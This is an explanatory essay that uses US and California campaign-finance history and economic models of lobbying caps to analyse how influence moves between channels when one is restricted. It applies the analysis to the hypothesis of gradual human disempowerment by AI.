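# How influence shifts when one route to power is closed, and what this means for human disempowerment by AI

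## What it means for influence to shift between channels

When a law closes one way of gaining influence over public decisions, the people who relied on it often turn to another. In November 2000, for example, California voters approved Proposition 34, which limited how much any one donor could give to a candidate for state office. By the 2006 race for governor, the limit was $22,300 per election. Angelo Tsakopoulos, a Sacramento land developer, wanted his friend and business partner Phil Angelides to win the Democratic nomination. The limit left him little room to help with donations, but California sets no limit on "independent expenditures", meaning campaign spending that nobody coordinates with the candidate who benefits. *The Big Spenders on the Side* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) reported that Tsakopoulos and his daughter had put $6 million into television advertisements for Angelides.

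The pair eventually spent more than $8.6 million, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Election Spending Tallied*. The committee that bought the advertisements spent $9.8 million in all. California's ethics agency calculated that this was 442 times what the committee could have given Angelides directly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Loophole in campaign rules cited*. Other donors did much the same on a smaller scale. The National Institute on Money in State Politics (2007) found that rich supporters commonly gave to a candidate's own campaign, sometimes up to the legal maximum, and then spent many times the limit independently.

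People who want to protect human influence from AI face the same difficulty, because many of their proposals also close one route at a time, such as by limiting political donations or requiring a human to approve automated decisions. They are worried about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human participation on which all three depend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the concept as an alternative to the older scenario of a sudden AI takeover. It starts from the observation that people steer large institutions explicitly, when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Pay for labor accounts for about 60% of US economic output. If AI did most of that work,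 firms and governments would lose much of their practical reason to serve people, as already happens to a degree in "rentier states", whose governments rely more on oil revenue than on taxes. People might stay prosperous throughout and even keep their formal authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both effective influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Gradual disempowerment remains a disputed hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

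The economy, the state and culture also act on one another, so influence has several routes. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby against regulation, pay for campaigns, advertise, and decide what its products show to millions of people by default. Favorable policy then raises its profits, which pay for more influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades spent money to shape both state policy and public attitudes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents acting alone, so the people using these routes in the near term will mostly be human owners and users of AI. A rule that closes one route leaves the others open. Using one institution to correct another also creates what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden, because the correction depends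 on the second institution staying responsive to people.

### Channels, stocks and flows

A *channel* is a route by which an actor turns resources into influence over decisions, such as donations, lobbying, advertising or control of a default setting. A *stock* is a store of resources, such as wealth, data or computing power, and a *flow* is a use of it. Tsakopoulos's fortune was a stock, and his donations and television advertising were flows. Proposition 34 limited one kind of flow, donations, but did not reduce the stock, so after reaching the limit he had the same fortune and the same reasons for using it.

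The *regulatory perimeter* is the line between what a rule covers and what it does not. In California, a good deal of political money lay outside it. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *The Billion Dollar Money Train* (2009) found that state candidates and officeholders had directly raised $1.007 billion since the contribution limits took effect. Their ordinary election committees, which the limits covered, raised $721 million. The remaining $285 million, or 28%, came in by other routes. It included $149 million raised by ballot-measure committees that the politicians controlled, which could accept contributions of any size, and $53 million raised by committees for other offices, which the politician might never seek. Another $40 million was "behested payments", which donors make to a project or organization at an official's request. The total excludes independent expenditures.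 Not all of the $285 million was evasion, because some of the ballot-measure money paid for real contests and some of the other committees had limits of their own.

*Displacement* is the movement of an activity or of influence from a channel that a rule has restricted to one that it has not. To say how much has moved, let *R* be the influence that a restriction removes from its own channel and *G* the influence that the actor regains through all other channels. The *displacement ratio* is then

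*d* = *G* / *R*

and the actor's total influence changes by *G* − *R*, which equals −(1 − *d*) × *R*.

Suppose that an actor has 500 units of influence across all channels and that a cap on donations removes 100 of them.

| Displacement ratio | Regained through other channels | Total afterwards | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | No displacement |
| 0.4 | 40 | 440 | Partial displacement |
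| 1 | 100 | 500 | Full displacement |
| 1.2 | 120 | 520 | Backfire |
| −0.2 | −20 | 380 | Diffusion of benefits |

At a ratio of 0.4, much of the influence moves to other channels, but the cap still reduces the total by 60 units. At a ratio of 1, the total doesn't fall at all. A ratio above 1 is a *backfire*, meaning that the total is larger than before the restriction. This could happen if the cap pushed the actor into a more effective channel that it had neglected. A negative ratio means that the other channels have lost influence too. For example, a senator might meet with a donor's lobbyist because the donor gives to the senator's campaign. Once the donations stop, the meetings may stop as well, although no rule forbids them. Criminologists call a reduction that spreads to places or channels outside the restriction a *diffusion of benefits*.

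A ratio of 0.4 means little if the cap removed only 2 units out of 500, because the ratio does not measure the size of the effect. An average can also obscure large differences between actors. Someone who can afford a television campaign may recover everything the cap removed, while someone who would have written a single $50,000 check may recover less. That gap can narrow once somebody has built a new route that others can use. Capitol Weekly's *‘Tsakopoulos Committee’ getting donations from other longtime Angelides supporters* reported that a lawyer and his wife each gave $25,000 to the committee that Tsakopoulos had funded, and $500 each to Angelides.

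A harder problem is that *R* depends on what would have happened without the restriction. Before 2006 the Tsakopoulos family had given about $3 million directly to Angelides's various campaigns over a decade. The $8.6 million of independent spending is about three times what the limit blocked if the family would otherwise have given him another $3 million for this race, and about equal to it if they would have given close to $9 million. The limit also may not have been the only cause of the spending, because Angelides faced a rival, Steve Westly, who had put $32.5 million of his own money into the race. The case shows that displacement can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. Statewide, independent spending on legislative races rose from $376,000 in 2000, just before the limits applied, to $23.5 million in 2006, but a comparison of two years cannot show how much of that rise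 the limits caused. California Common Cause, an advocacy group that favors contribution limits, compared California cities before and after a later state law set default limits, and reported that cities with limits saw no resulting increase in independent spending.

### Activity, influence and harm

The calculation for the Tsakopoulos family was in dollars, so it measured only activity. People who argue about displacement often conflate the activity that moves, the influence that activity produces after it moves, and the harm that results. These three quantities can change by different amounts, or in opposite directions.

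A dollar may buy less influence in its new channel. In 2006 an independent group paid more than a candidate for the same airtime, because federal rules limited what television stations could charge candidates but not other buyers, according to the California political blog post *latest on angelides ie campaign* (2006). An independent group also cannot ask the candidate what to say. A spokeswoman for one state senate candidate told the Los Angeles Times that her campaign had no idea whether the outside committees would keep to its message. Outside money can also become a campaign issue. In a 2006 state senate primary, John Dutra had heavy independent backing and lost to Ellen Corbett, whose campaign manager attacked him as a servant of special interests. But in another senate primary that year, Lou Correa raised less than his opponent, received $1.1 million in independent support to the opponent's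 $68,926, and won.

So influence can fall even if all the money moves to the open channel. How far it falls is hard to tell from a single election, because the ratio compares what the money achieved in the open channel with what it would have achieved in the closed one, and nobody can observe the second for a single race. Angelides won the nomination in June 2006 and lost the general election in November, so the $9.8 million may have bought nothing lasting, but he might equally have lost in November with $9.8 million of direct donations.

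The same amount of influence may do more or less harm depending on the channel. The harm Proposition 34 was meant to prevent was corruption and the appearance of it. Some behested payments went to worthwhile charities, which is presumably better than the same money going into attack advertisements. Yet money that moved from campaign contributions to behested payments became harder for voters to see, because California required officials to report a behested payment only once a single source had given $5,000 in a year, while candidates had to report contributions above $100. In its earlier study of independent spending, the ethics agency concluded that such spending had "thwarted the will of the people". Its evidence was mostly spending totals, with some races in which it believed the money had changed the result. That is good evidence about activity, weaker evidence about influence, and very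 little evidence about whether the officials who won governed differently.

### Displacement by strategy and by incentive

Tsakopoulos knew what he wanted and found a legal way to pay for it. This is displacement by strategy, in which an actor who meets a restriction looks for a way around it. Politicians who opened committees for offices they did not intend to seek did the same. Darry Sragow, a consultant who ran an independent campaign for the California Chamber of Commerce, told the Los Angeles Times that when candidates cannot easily raise enough, "mechanisms are inevitably created to ensure that there is adequate money." The best-known form of this expectation is the hydraulic theory, set out in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (Issacharoff and Karlan, 1999), that political money, like water, finds another way when one outlet closes.

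Displacement by incentive happens without such a search. Many actors move towards whatever a rule still allows, each for ordinary reasons, and their combined choices undo part of the restriction. A mobile network, for example, earns a fee whenever someone on another network calls one of its customers, so networks compete for customers with cheap deals. If a regulator cuts the fee, each customer is worth less and the deals get worse, even if no network intends to defeat the regulator. This is called the *waterbed effect*, a rise in one of a firm's prices when a regulator pushes another down. The economist Paul Geroski coined the term during a British inquiry that began in 1997, according to *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony* (Genakos and Valletti, 2009). The third idea, *regulatory arbitrage*, comes from the study of finance and means moving an activity to a legal form or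 place where a rule does not apply, while its economic substance stays the same. It can happen either way, because a bank can arrange it deliberately or customers can slowly move to lenders the rule does not cover.

The distinction affects how a government can respond. It can forbid a strategic maneuver, for example by banning coordination between a candidate and an outside group, although enforcement may be rare. In 2006, staff at California's ethics agency could find only one case in which it had fined a supposedly independent committee that turned out to have links to a candidate. Drift has no culprit, so the government has to change incentives instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect most gradual disempowerment to happen through drift, as companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, states because their rivals do, and individuals because it helps them. They also expect some evasion, because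 the more value a limit on AI gives up, the more anyone stands to gain by getting around it.

None of the three ideas determines the size of the displacement ratio. The comparison to water that always finds another outlet suggests a ratio near 1, whereas Genakos and Valletti describe the waterbed effect as strong but incomplete. The ratio has to be estimated from cases where someone has restricted a channel and someone else has tried to measure the result: political money, American state laws on AI, human review of automated decisions, online advertising, platform prices, bank lending and crime. Each case can help show how much came back and through which channels. If the ratio is usually close to 1, closing channels one by one will do little against influence that rests on AI wealth, and the stock of wealth itself will have to be reduced. If it is usually well below 1, a restriction is worth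 having even if some influence gets around it.

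## Limits on political money in the United States, 1974 to 2026

The hydraulic theory comes from American campaign finance law. Since 1974, Congress has closed several channels for political money and the courts have opened others, so donors have repeatedly had to rearrange their giving. Money moved at almost every step, though not always because of a limit.

The modern rules grew partly out of a deal between President Nixon and the dairy industry, which Justice Elena Kagan described in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The Nixon administration had decided not to raise price supports for milk. After meeting industry leaders, Nixon changed his mind and told aides to announce the increase only if the dairymen reaffirmed a $2 million pledge to his campaign. They agreed, he announced the increase, and the money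 began to arrive.

In 1974 Congress amended the Federal Election Campaign Act to prevent such trades. A donor could give a candidate no more than $1,000 per election. Congress also limited spending by campaigns and by outside individuals and groups. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions, because a large gift can be part of a corrupt bargain. It struck down the limits on spending, because spending money to spread one's views is protected speech. Congress had meant the two kinds of limit to work together, and Issacharoff and Karlan conclude that the Court essentially rewrote the law by keeping only one of them.

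### The hydraulic argument

Candidates could now spend as much as they could raise, but each donor could give only $1,000. The law professors Issacharoff and Karlan compare the candidate to a starving man who may visit a buffet as often as he likes but has only a thimble-sized spoon. A politician who could once have asked one supporter for $100,000 now had to find a hundred supporters, and fundraising took up most of the working day. Representative Bob Edgar said that it filled 80% of his time and his staff's. Very rich candidates avoided the problem by funding their own campaigns. The limit stayed at $1,000 until 2002, so inflation reduced its real value. It is $3,500 today, about half of what $1,000 in 1974 would be worth now.

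Donors still cared about the result and thought money helped, so they had reason to look for other outlets. This is the reasoning behind the claim that political money "has to go somewhere". Issacharoff and Karlan expected it to move away from candidates in stages. If the law restricts candidates, donors will give to parties. If it also restricts parties, they will give to political action committees or to groups that spend independently. If it restricts those too, a newspaper owner can still use the paper to help a favored candidate.

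They also mean that money, like water, is part of a wider system. A party has reasons to soften a donor's demands because it wants to win many seats and must hold together voters who disagree about a great deal. A group with a single cause has fewer such reasons, and it can often raise more money by attacking. A limit that drives money from parties to such groups could leave politics more polarized and less accountable, even if it reduced the total amount of money. This part of the argument depends on only some of the money moving.

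Donors were reluctant to switch to independent spending, however. It can annoy the candidate it is supposed to help, who loses some control of the campaign, and it openly offends the opponent, who may win. Many organizations would rather give directly to both sides. Issacharoff and Karlan treat this reluctance as something a tight enough contribution limit overcomes, but the reluctance also implies that a dollar of independent spending earns less goodwill than a dollar of contributions.

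Issacharoff and Karlan draw their evidence mainly from Wisconsin and Minnesota. Independent spending in Wisconsin rose sharply after contribution limits took effect in 1994, and a state commission later rejected some tighter limits for fear of pushing more money out of candidates' campaigns. In 1998 Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin, a leading advocate of reform, voluntarily restricted his own campaign's finances. When he fell in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran a media blitz that helped to save his seat. Minnesota had strong spending limits and publicly funded debates that year, and outside groups did not spend independently. The former professional wrestler Jesse Ventura won the race for governor. Issacharoff and Karlan expected rich groups to learn from his victory and spend independently next time. But the Minnesota election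 counts partly against their argument, because the money kept out of campaigns apparently wasn't used to influence the election in other ways.

### From PACs to super PACs

A political action committee, or PAC, collects money from many people and gives it to candidates. The 1974 law allowed a typical PAC to give a candidate $5,000 per election, five times the limit for an individual. PAC contributions to congressional candidates rose from about $12.5 million in the 1974 elections to more than $100 million a decade later. The cap on individuals probably explains some of the rise, since it made PACs more useful by comparison. But the same law let companies with government contracts set up PACs, and in 1975 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) confirmed that a company could pay a PAC's running costs. We cannot tell from the totals how much of the rise came from the cap and how much came from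 the looser rules for PACs.

PACs had to report their donors, so anyone who checked could see where the money came from. But a PAC's name could still mislead. Issacharoff and Karlan give the example of Citizens for Preservation of Martin County, a Florida group that large developers financed. A voter who saw only the name might have taken it for a conservation group.

Next was "soft money", which parties raised outside the federal limits, officially for state elections and general party work. Companies and unions could give it directly from their own funds, in any amount. The national parties raised about $86 million of it for the 1992 elections and nearly $500 million for those of 2000. The $1,000 contribution limit gave donors a motive, but it didn't change in those years, so it cannot by itself explain the nearly sixfold rise. Regulators had opened the channel in the late 1970s by letting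 parties pay part of their shared costs with unrestricted money. In the 1990s the parties learned to use it for "issue ads", which praised or attacked a candidate without telling people how to vote. The drawback of soft money was the size of the contributions, though the national parties had to disclose their soft money donors from 1991 and still had to answer to voters for how they used the money.

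Congress banned national parties from raising soft money in 2002 through the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, which Feingold sponsored with Senator John McCain. The act also raised the limit on an individual's donation to a candidate from $1,000 to $2,000. The soft money ban is the clearest case of a limit in this sequence because it closed a channel worth about half a billion dollars per election cycle. Some of the money moved to "527 groups", named after a section of the tax code, which could accept donations of any size as long as they didn't expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The 527 groups active in federal elections raised about $150 million in the 2002 cycle and a little over $400 million in the 2004 cycle. That increase is about half of the soft money the parties had lost, although the presidential race would have attracted extra money in 2004 anyway.

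The 527 groups also disclosed their donors, but voters could not punish the groups at the polls. Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, for example, attacked John Kerry's war record in 2004 but had no candidates of its own for voters to reject. The parties recovered faster than many people had expected. For the 2004 elections they raised more in limited donations alone than they had raised in limited and soft money together four years earlier. Displacement looks complete when measured in dollars, but much of the new money came from people who gave far less each, so the parties' recovery did not by itself restore the influence of donors who had given $500,000.

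In 2010, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions could spend without limit on elections as long as they did so independently of candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that groups that only spend independently may accept contributions of any size. Together the decisions created the super PAC, which AI companies and investors have since adopted. Individuals had been free to buy their own political advertising since *Buckley*. *SpeechNow* added the right to pool unlimited sums with other people and have professionals spend them.

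Super PACs spent about $63 million on the 2010 elections and about $610 million on the 2012 elections. They have to name their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own contributors secret. Such nonprofits were the least transparent channel for political money since 1974. They could now also advertise more freely, and groups that did not disclose their donors reported spending roughly $300 million in 2012.

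### Reverse hydraulics

Kang, in *After Citizens United*, thought the 2010 Citizens United ruling might prove to be the most important campaign finance decision in decades, and he described what followed as "reverse hydraulics". In his account on the Election Law Blog, money had long flowed around the channels that the law restricted, and when the courts removed a restriction, it rushed back to the more direct route. At the margin, it also moved away from candidates and parties, whose fundraising was still subject to limits, even though no contribution limit had been lowered in 2010.

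Growth in political spending through a channel that a court has opened is weak evidence about whether caps fail. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a super PAC. If she would otherwise have given it to a candidate, and only the contribution limit stopped her, then the limit displaced the money. If she would have kept it had the courts not allowed her to pool it with other people's, then the ruling created new political spending. The super PAC's accounts would look the same in both cases, so a rise from $63 million to $610 million in two years is strong evidence that the rulings mattered, but much weaker evidence about the effect of limits on contributions to candidates.

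If money returns to a channel when it reopens, courts might be able to draw it out of secretive groups by loosening the limits on donations that must be disclosed. Chief Justice John Roberts made a version of this argument in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), when the Supreme Court struck down the $123,200 limit on what one person could give to all federal candidates and committees combined in a two-year cycle. He wrote that such limits may encourage money to move away from organizations that have to disclose it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, also welcomed the prospect of more money going to politicians in limited, public amounts.

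Haan (2014), in *The CEO and the Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Deregulation*, doubted that the money would come back, because some donors use secretive groups for their secrecy. Within days of the *McCutcheon* decision, Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser, after a public controversy over $1,000 he had given six years earlier to a campaign against same-sex marriage in California. An executive who wanted to avoid a similar controversy would give in secret or not at all, whatever the legal limit. The old limit also affected few donors. According to Haan, only 591 people gave federal candidates the maximum total allowed in 2012.

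### NRSC v. FEC and the limits on parties

The Supreme Court opened another channel for political money on June 30, 2026, when it struck down, by 6 votes to 3, the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Since 1996, parties had been free to spend unlimited amounts independently. But if they consulted the candidate, federal law limited them to between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House race, and to as much as $4,071,800 for a Senate race in the largest state. Coordinated spending often means advertising that the party and the candidate plan together, but the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Invalidates Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits* explains that it can also mean the party pays the campaign's invoices. Limits still apply to a party's direct gifts to a candidate.

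Congress adopted the coordination limits in 1974 to reduce campaign spending, a purpose the Court no longer accepts. Their defenders instead argued that they protected the limits on contributions. If a party can pay all of a candidate's bills, a donor who has reached the contribution limit can give to the party and expect the money to reach the candidate.

Kagan's dissent sets out the route in detail. An individual may give a candidate $7,000, counting the primary and general elections together. But the candidate can also form a joint fundraising committee with the national party and 50 state parties. A single check to that committee can then include:

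- $7,000 for the candidate
- $44,300 for the national party
- $10,000 for each of the 50 state parties, or $500,000 in all

The total is $551,300. State parties commonly pass their share on to the national party, sometimes on the same day. On one day in October 2020, the Alaska Republican Party received nearly $2.7 million from a committee of this kind and transferred exactly that amount to the national party. Before the 2026 ruling, the national party could spend most of this money only in ways that helped the candidate indirectly. Now it can pay for the candidate's advertising, rent and catering. By Kagan's calculation, a donor can route about 80 times the contribution limit to one candidate. This route depends partly on *McCutcheon*, because a check of $551,300 would have broken the old overall limit of $123,200.

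Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, agreed that the government may prevent people from getting around the contribution limits, but he thought the limits themselves, earmarking rules and disclosure rules did enough. Earmarking rules treat a gift to a party as a gift to a candidate if the donor directs it there. Disclosure rules let the public see who gave what, and the internet has made them more effective. The party also decides where the money goes, so a donor who only hopes it will reach a particular candidate has not made a corrupt bargain. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court now allows limits on campaign money only to prevent an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one, and no longer to curb a donor's wider influence over politicians.

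Kagan answered that the route she described needs no earmark. A candidate can promise a favor in return for a check to the joint committee, and the donor can write the check without giving any instructions. Disclosure would show the size of the gift but not the promise. The majority pointed out that most states largely allow parties to coordinate with their candidates, and that no evidence of corruption by this route has emerged there. This evidence is relevant but limited, because both sides of a corrupt bargain have strong reasons to hide it. It also leaves out any influence donors gained without a bargain, which is the kind that matters most for gradual disempowerment.

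Displacement was also one of the majority's reasons for removing the limits. Kavanaugh argued that they had weakened parties relative to super PACs and other outside groups, which can receive and spend unlimited sums. He cited 2024 figures of $15.7 billion raised by PACs and $2.7 billion raised by parties. The first figure covers PACs of every kind, so it exaggerates the advantage of super PACs. Kagan replied that if the Court was worried about the imbalance, it should look to *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, the decisions that had created it.

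### What the first filings show

If Kang is right, the ruling should draw some money back from super PACs to parties. Many people in politics expected this. Lawyers at the firm Skadden wrote in *NRSC v. FEC* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026) that unlimited coordination might make national parties more appealing to donors. By mid-July the parties were boasting that they had regained influence (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Parties Boast Renewed Influence in Campaign World*). *GOP poised to flex midterm cash advantage after Supreme Court win* (Colorado Politics, 2026) predicted that super PACs would matter less.

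Federal filings for July and August show that parties immediately began spending above the former national limits. Republican committees supporting House and Senate candidates exceeded them by more than $48 million, according to Reuters figures reproduced in *Republican Coordinated Campaign Spending Surges* (Goddard, 2026). Their Democratic counterparts exceeded them by just under $4 million.

These figures cover how the parties spent their money, not where it came from. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, told supporters that it had historically produced most of its advertising independently of candidates. It can now consult candidates on similar advertisements, which raises coordinated spending even if no money moves from super PACs to the party. Some of the money was also raised before the ruling. The Republican National Committee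 held about $125 million at the end of May, a month before the ruling, and MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, had reported more than $300 million, according to Colorado Politics. Showing that money had returned to the parties would require evidence that super PACs raised less than they otherwise would have and that the same donors gave more to parties.

The remaining limits also make it unlikely that much money will move back from super PACs. Someone who gives $10 million to a super PAC can send only $551,300 through the joint committee Kagan described. This shift may therefore be strongest among donors who are rich but not enormously rich.

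Parties could gain influence even if donors don't change how much they give. Candidates get discounted television rates, which the NRSC said were 3 to 13 times cheaper than what other buyers pay. If parties can get the same rates for coordinated advertising, the money they already have will buy far more airtime. A lower court was still considering that question when the Supreme Court ruled, and lawyers for the Democrats argued that the discount covers only a candidate's own spending. The ruling gave both parties the same legal right, but Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* reported that the NRSC acknowledged its effect was "asymmetric", because a committee gains more from it the more it raises.

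### Is there a fixed amount of political money?

How much donors spend on politics depends on what they expect to get for it, and they can also keep their money, invest it or give it to a hospital. A limit that leaves only clumsy or embarrassing channels may therefore persuade some of them to spend less. A new channel that works well may attract people who had never given before. The total can therefore change, although comparing money to water suggests that it is fixed and that whatever leaves one channel must turn up in another.

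This objection applies more to Issacharoff and Karlan's metaphor than to their argument. They define political money as what people "wish to spend" on persuading voters, candidates and officials, which can grow or shrink. They also warn that reform could increase the role of money, which would be impossible if the amount were fixed. However, many people remember their claim that political money never really disappears into thin air. That is a prediction about donors, and it could be wrong for some of them. Haan expected some business leaders to stop giving altogether after what happened to Eich.

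Haan also argues that when ordinary citizens feel outspent, they may turn from elections to their power as customers. In 2010, soon after *Citizens United*, customers boycotted the retailer Target over a $150,000 donation to a group supporting a candidate for governor of Minnesota who opposed same-sex marriage, and the company quickly apologized. In a 2013 survey, 42% of Americans said they had boycotted a product or company in the past year, though the survey does not show that court decisions on campaign money caused any of those boycotts. If Haan is right, lifting a limit on rich donors can also cause displacement, as people with less money look for influence elsewhere.

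## Whether caps and bans on political money reduce influence

The hydraulic theory predicts where money will go after a limit takes effect, but not whether donors end up with less influence. Economists have studied that question with a simple model of two lobbyists competing for the same favor, in which a cap can raise total spending even if no money moves to another channel.

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, treat lobbying as an auction in which everyone pays. A politician has one prize to give, such as a government contract. Whichever lobbyist spends more wins it, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one lobbyist and 40 to the other. The weaker lobbyist will never spend more than 40, so the stronger one could always win by spending just over 40. But if it did that every time, the weaker one would give up, the stronger one could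 then win with almost nothing, and the weaker one would have a reason to return. So both have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the stronger lobbyist picks an amount at random between 0 and 40, which averages 20. The weaker one stays out 60% of the time and otherwise does the same, so it spends 8 on average. Expected total spending is

(40 / 2) × (1 + 40 / 100) = 28

and the stronger lobbyist wins 80% of the time.

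Now suppose the law caps spending at 18. The stronger lobbyist can no longer outbid a rival who spends the maximum. The weaker one values the prize at 40, so spending 18 for an even chance of winning is worthwhile, because that chance is worth 20. Both spend 18, and the total rises to 36, so the cap backfires within the channel it restricts. The stronger lobbyist spends slightly less than before, but the weaker one spends more than twice as much.

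| Cap on each lobbyist | Expected total spending | Stronger lobbyist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None, or between 20 and 40 | 28 | 80% |
| 18 | 36 | 50% |
| 14 | 28 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |

Total spending is a poor guide to influence here. The cap of 18 raises total spending by more than a quarter but cuts the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning from 80% to 50%. Che and Gale count that lower chance as a loss, because the prize goes more often to the lobbyist who values it less. They add that this may be wrong when a company faces a large, loosely organized group such as consumers. Each consumer is tempted to let others pay, so the group spends less than the prize is worth to it, and a cap that improves its chances may benefit society. Someone worried about concentrated influence could therefore welcome a cap even if it raised total spending.

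*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested the model in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, where 240 participants, mainly students, played versions of the auction for money. The prize was worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other. In theory, a cap of 29 should have raised the average total bid from 40 to 58. The actual average was 45.7 without an effective cap and 45.4 with the cap, so the predicted backfire did not appear. Weaker players raised their average bid from 12.4 to 20.2, but stronger players cut theirs from 33.3 to 25.2. The contest did become more equal, as the average bids and payoffs imply that the stronger player's share of wins fell from about 78% to about 65%.

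### When a lobbyist can get around the cap

In Che and Gale's model, nobody can exceed the cap at any price. Kaplan and Wettstein point out in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (2006) that real caps are rarely so strict. After the 1999 Israeli elections, the winning candidate's party paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance laws. Strict rules limited how the University of Oregon could recruit athletes, so it spent $3 million on a football locker room.

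Suppose that lobbyists can exceed the cap of 18, but each dollar's worth of effect above it costs them two dollars, because of fines or because the alternative is less efficient. The weaker lobbyist will still spend up to 40 in total, which now buys 29 dollars' worth of effect. The stronger one can still match that and go slightly higher. The expected costs therefore remain 20 for the stronger lobbyist and 8 for the weaker, and the stronger one still wins 80% of the time, although the politician receives less money. Measured by the chance of winning, the displacement ratio is exactly 1, as the simplest version of the hydraulic theory predicts.

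This result depends on the cap raising the cost of influence in the same way for both lobbyists. Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*, accept that a fine leaves total cost unchanged, but show that other caps that can be exceeded can still narrow the gap between lobbyists. If one lobbyist is better at raising money and the other relies more on volunteers or personal effort, a cap on money hurts the fundraiser more, so competition becomes closer and total cost rises. By the same logic, a cap could widen the gap if the stronger side found it easier to get around. The California donors who could pay for their own television campaigns were in that position.

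The prediction that caps raise spending also depends on the model's assumptions. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine let the politician favor one lobbyist's policy and find that tightening a binding cap always reduces expected contributions. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002) find that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the total a government should expect beforehand.

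A cap can also change the number of lobbies. In the bargaining model of *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, a moderate cap strengthens a lobby's position against the politician, which makes forming one more worthwhile. Evidence from US states fits this prediction. Very strict caps on contributions from political action committees (PACs) reduced the number of PACs, but looser caps increased it.

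### Outside spending in 20 states

The best-known recent evidence for the hydraulic theory comes from La Raja and Schaffner's *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015). Like Issacharoff and Karlan, they argue that limits on parties push money towards groups that make politics more polarized. To test whether such limits redirect money, they compared independent spending in state legislative races in 20 states, using reports collected by the National Institute on Money in State Politics.

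In states that limited what parties could raise or give, issue groups spent more than 6 cents independently for every dollar of political contributions between 2006 and 2012. Democratic Party organizations spent just over 4 cents, Republican ones about 3.5, and labor unions and business groups about 2 each. In states without party limits, independent spending was very small. Parties thus accounted for more than two-fifths of independent spending in the states with limits, where they used it to back candidates they could not support as freely in other ways.

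The pattern is striking, but it comes from comparing different states, not the same states before and after a limit. Only three or four of the 20 states, depending on the comparison, had no party limits. Arizona, Maine and Minnesota had especially high independent spending, and all three offered candidates public money if they capped their own spending, which gave supporters another reason to spend outside the campaign. Minnesota's high spending also fits Issacharoff and Karlan's prediction that groups there would learn to spend independently after staying out of the 1998 race. Close competition for control of the legislature seems to have mattered too.

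The measure is also a problem. La Raja and Schaffner divide outside spending by contributions so that California's huge sums don't dominate the results, but this means a limit that reduced contributions would raise the ratio even if outside groups spent no more. That probably explains only a little of the difference, because parties supply just 16% of challengers' money on average even where the law doesn't restrict them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that money moves to outside groups when parties face limits, but it cannot give a displacement ratio, because nobody knows how much the parties in the restricted states would otherwise have spent.

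La Raja and Schaffner also cite Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), who found that election spending has grown roughly in line with national income, apparently regardless of what the law allowed. This is consistent with a fixed demand for political spending, but a national total cannot show whether the same people were spending or what they got for their money.

### What happened after real bans

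Studies that follow the same places over time give better evidence about influence. Weschle (2024) notes that research in the last 10 to 15 years has had more detailed data and better methods for identifying causes. One such method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in an outcome in states that adopted a ban and subtracts the change over the same years in states that did not. It works if both groups would have changed by similar amounts without the ban.

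Hall (2015), in *Systemic Effects of Campaign Spending*, used this design to study bans on corporate contributions to campaigns for US state legislatures, and found that the bans had a large effect on election results. When a party's share of all contributions rises by one percentage point, its share of seats rises by about half a point. In a 100-seat chamber, a party whose share of contributions fell by 4 points because of a ban would lose about 2 seats. If the banned money had all returned through other channels and bought the same results, the bans would not have changed the balance of seats. Hall's finding is therefore evidence that displacement was incomplete, at least for influence over who won.

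Evidence from the removal of caps is similar. The *Buckley* ruling of 1976 also ended caps on campaign spending in 26 states. Harvey (2020) compared those states with the rest, matching them on earlier levels and trends in Republican success, and found that Republicans' vote shares in races for governor and the state legislature rose once the caps were gone. The caps had evidently held back spending that affected election results, although an effect on one party's votes doesn't show which donors gained influence.

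Bans on independent corporate spending seem to have mattered less. La Raja (2012) noted that researchers knew remarkably little about how well such laws worked, and La Raja and Schaffner later found that the bans had little effect. This may be because companies recovered their influence by other routes, or because the bans removed very little of it in the first place. The second explanation is plausible because companies have reason to avoid public partisanship. La Raja and Schaffner report that after *Citizens United*, advocacy groups and unions made more use of the new freedom to spend than companies did.

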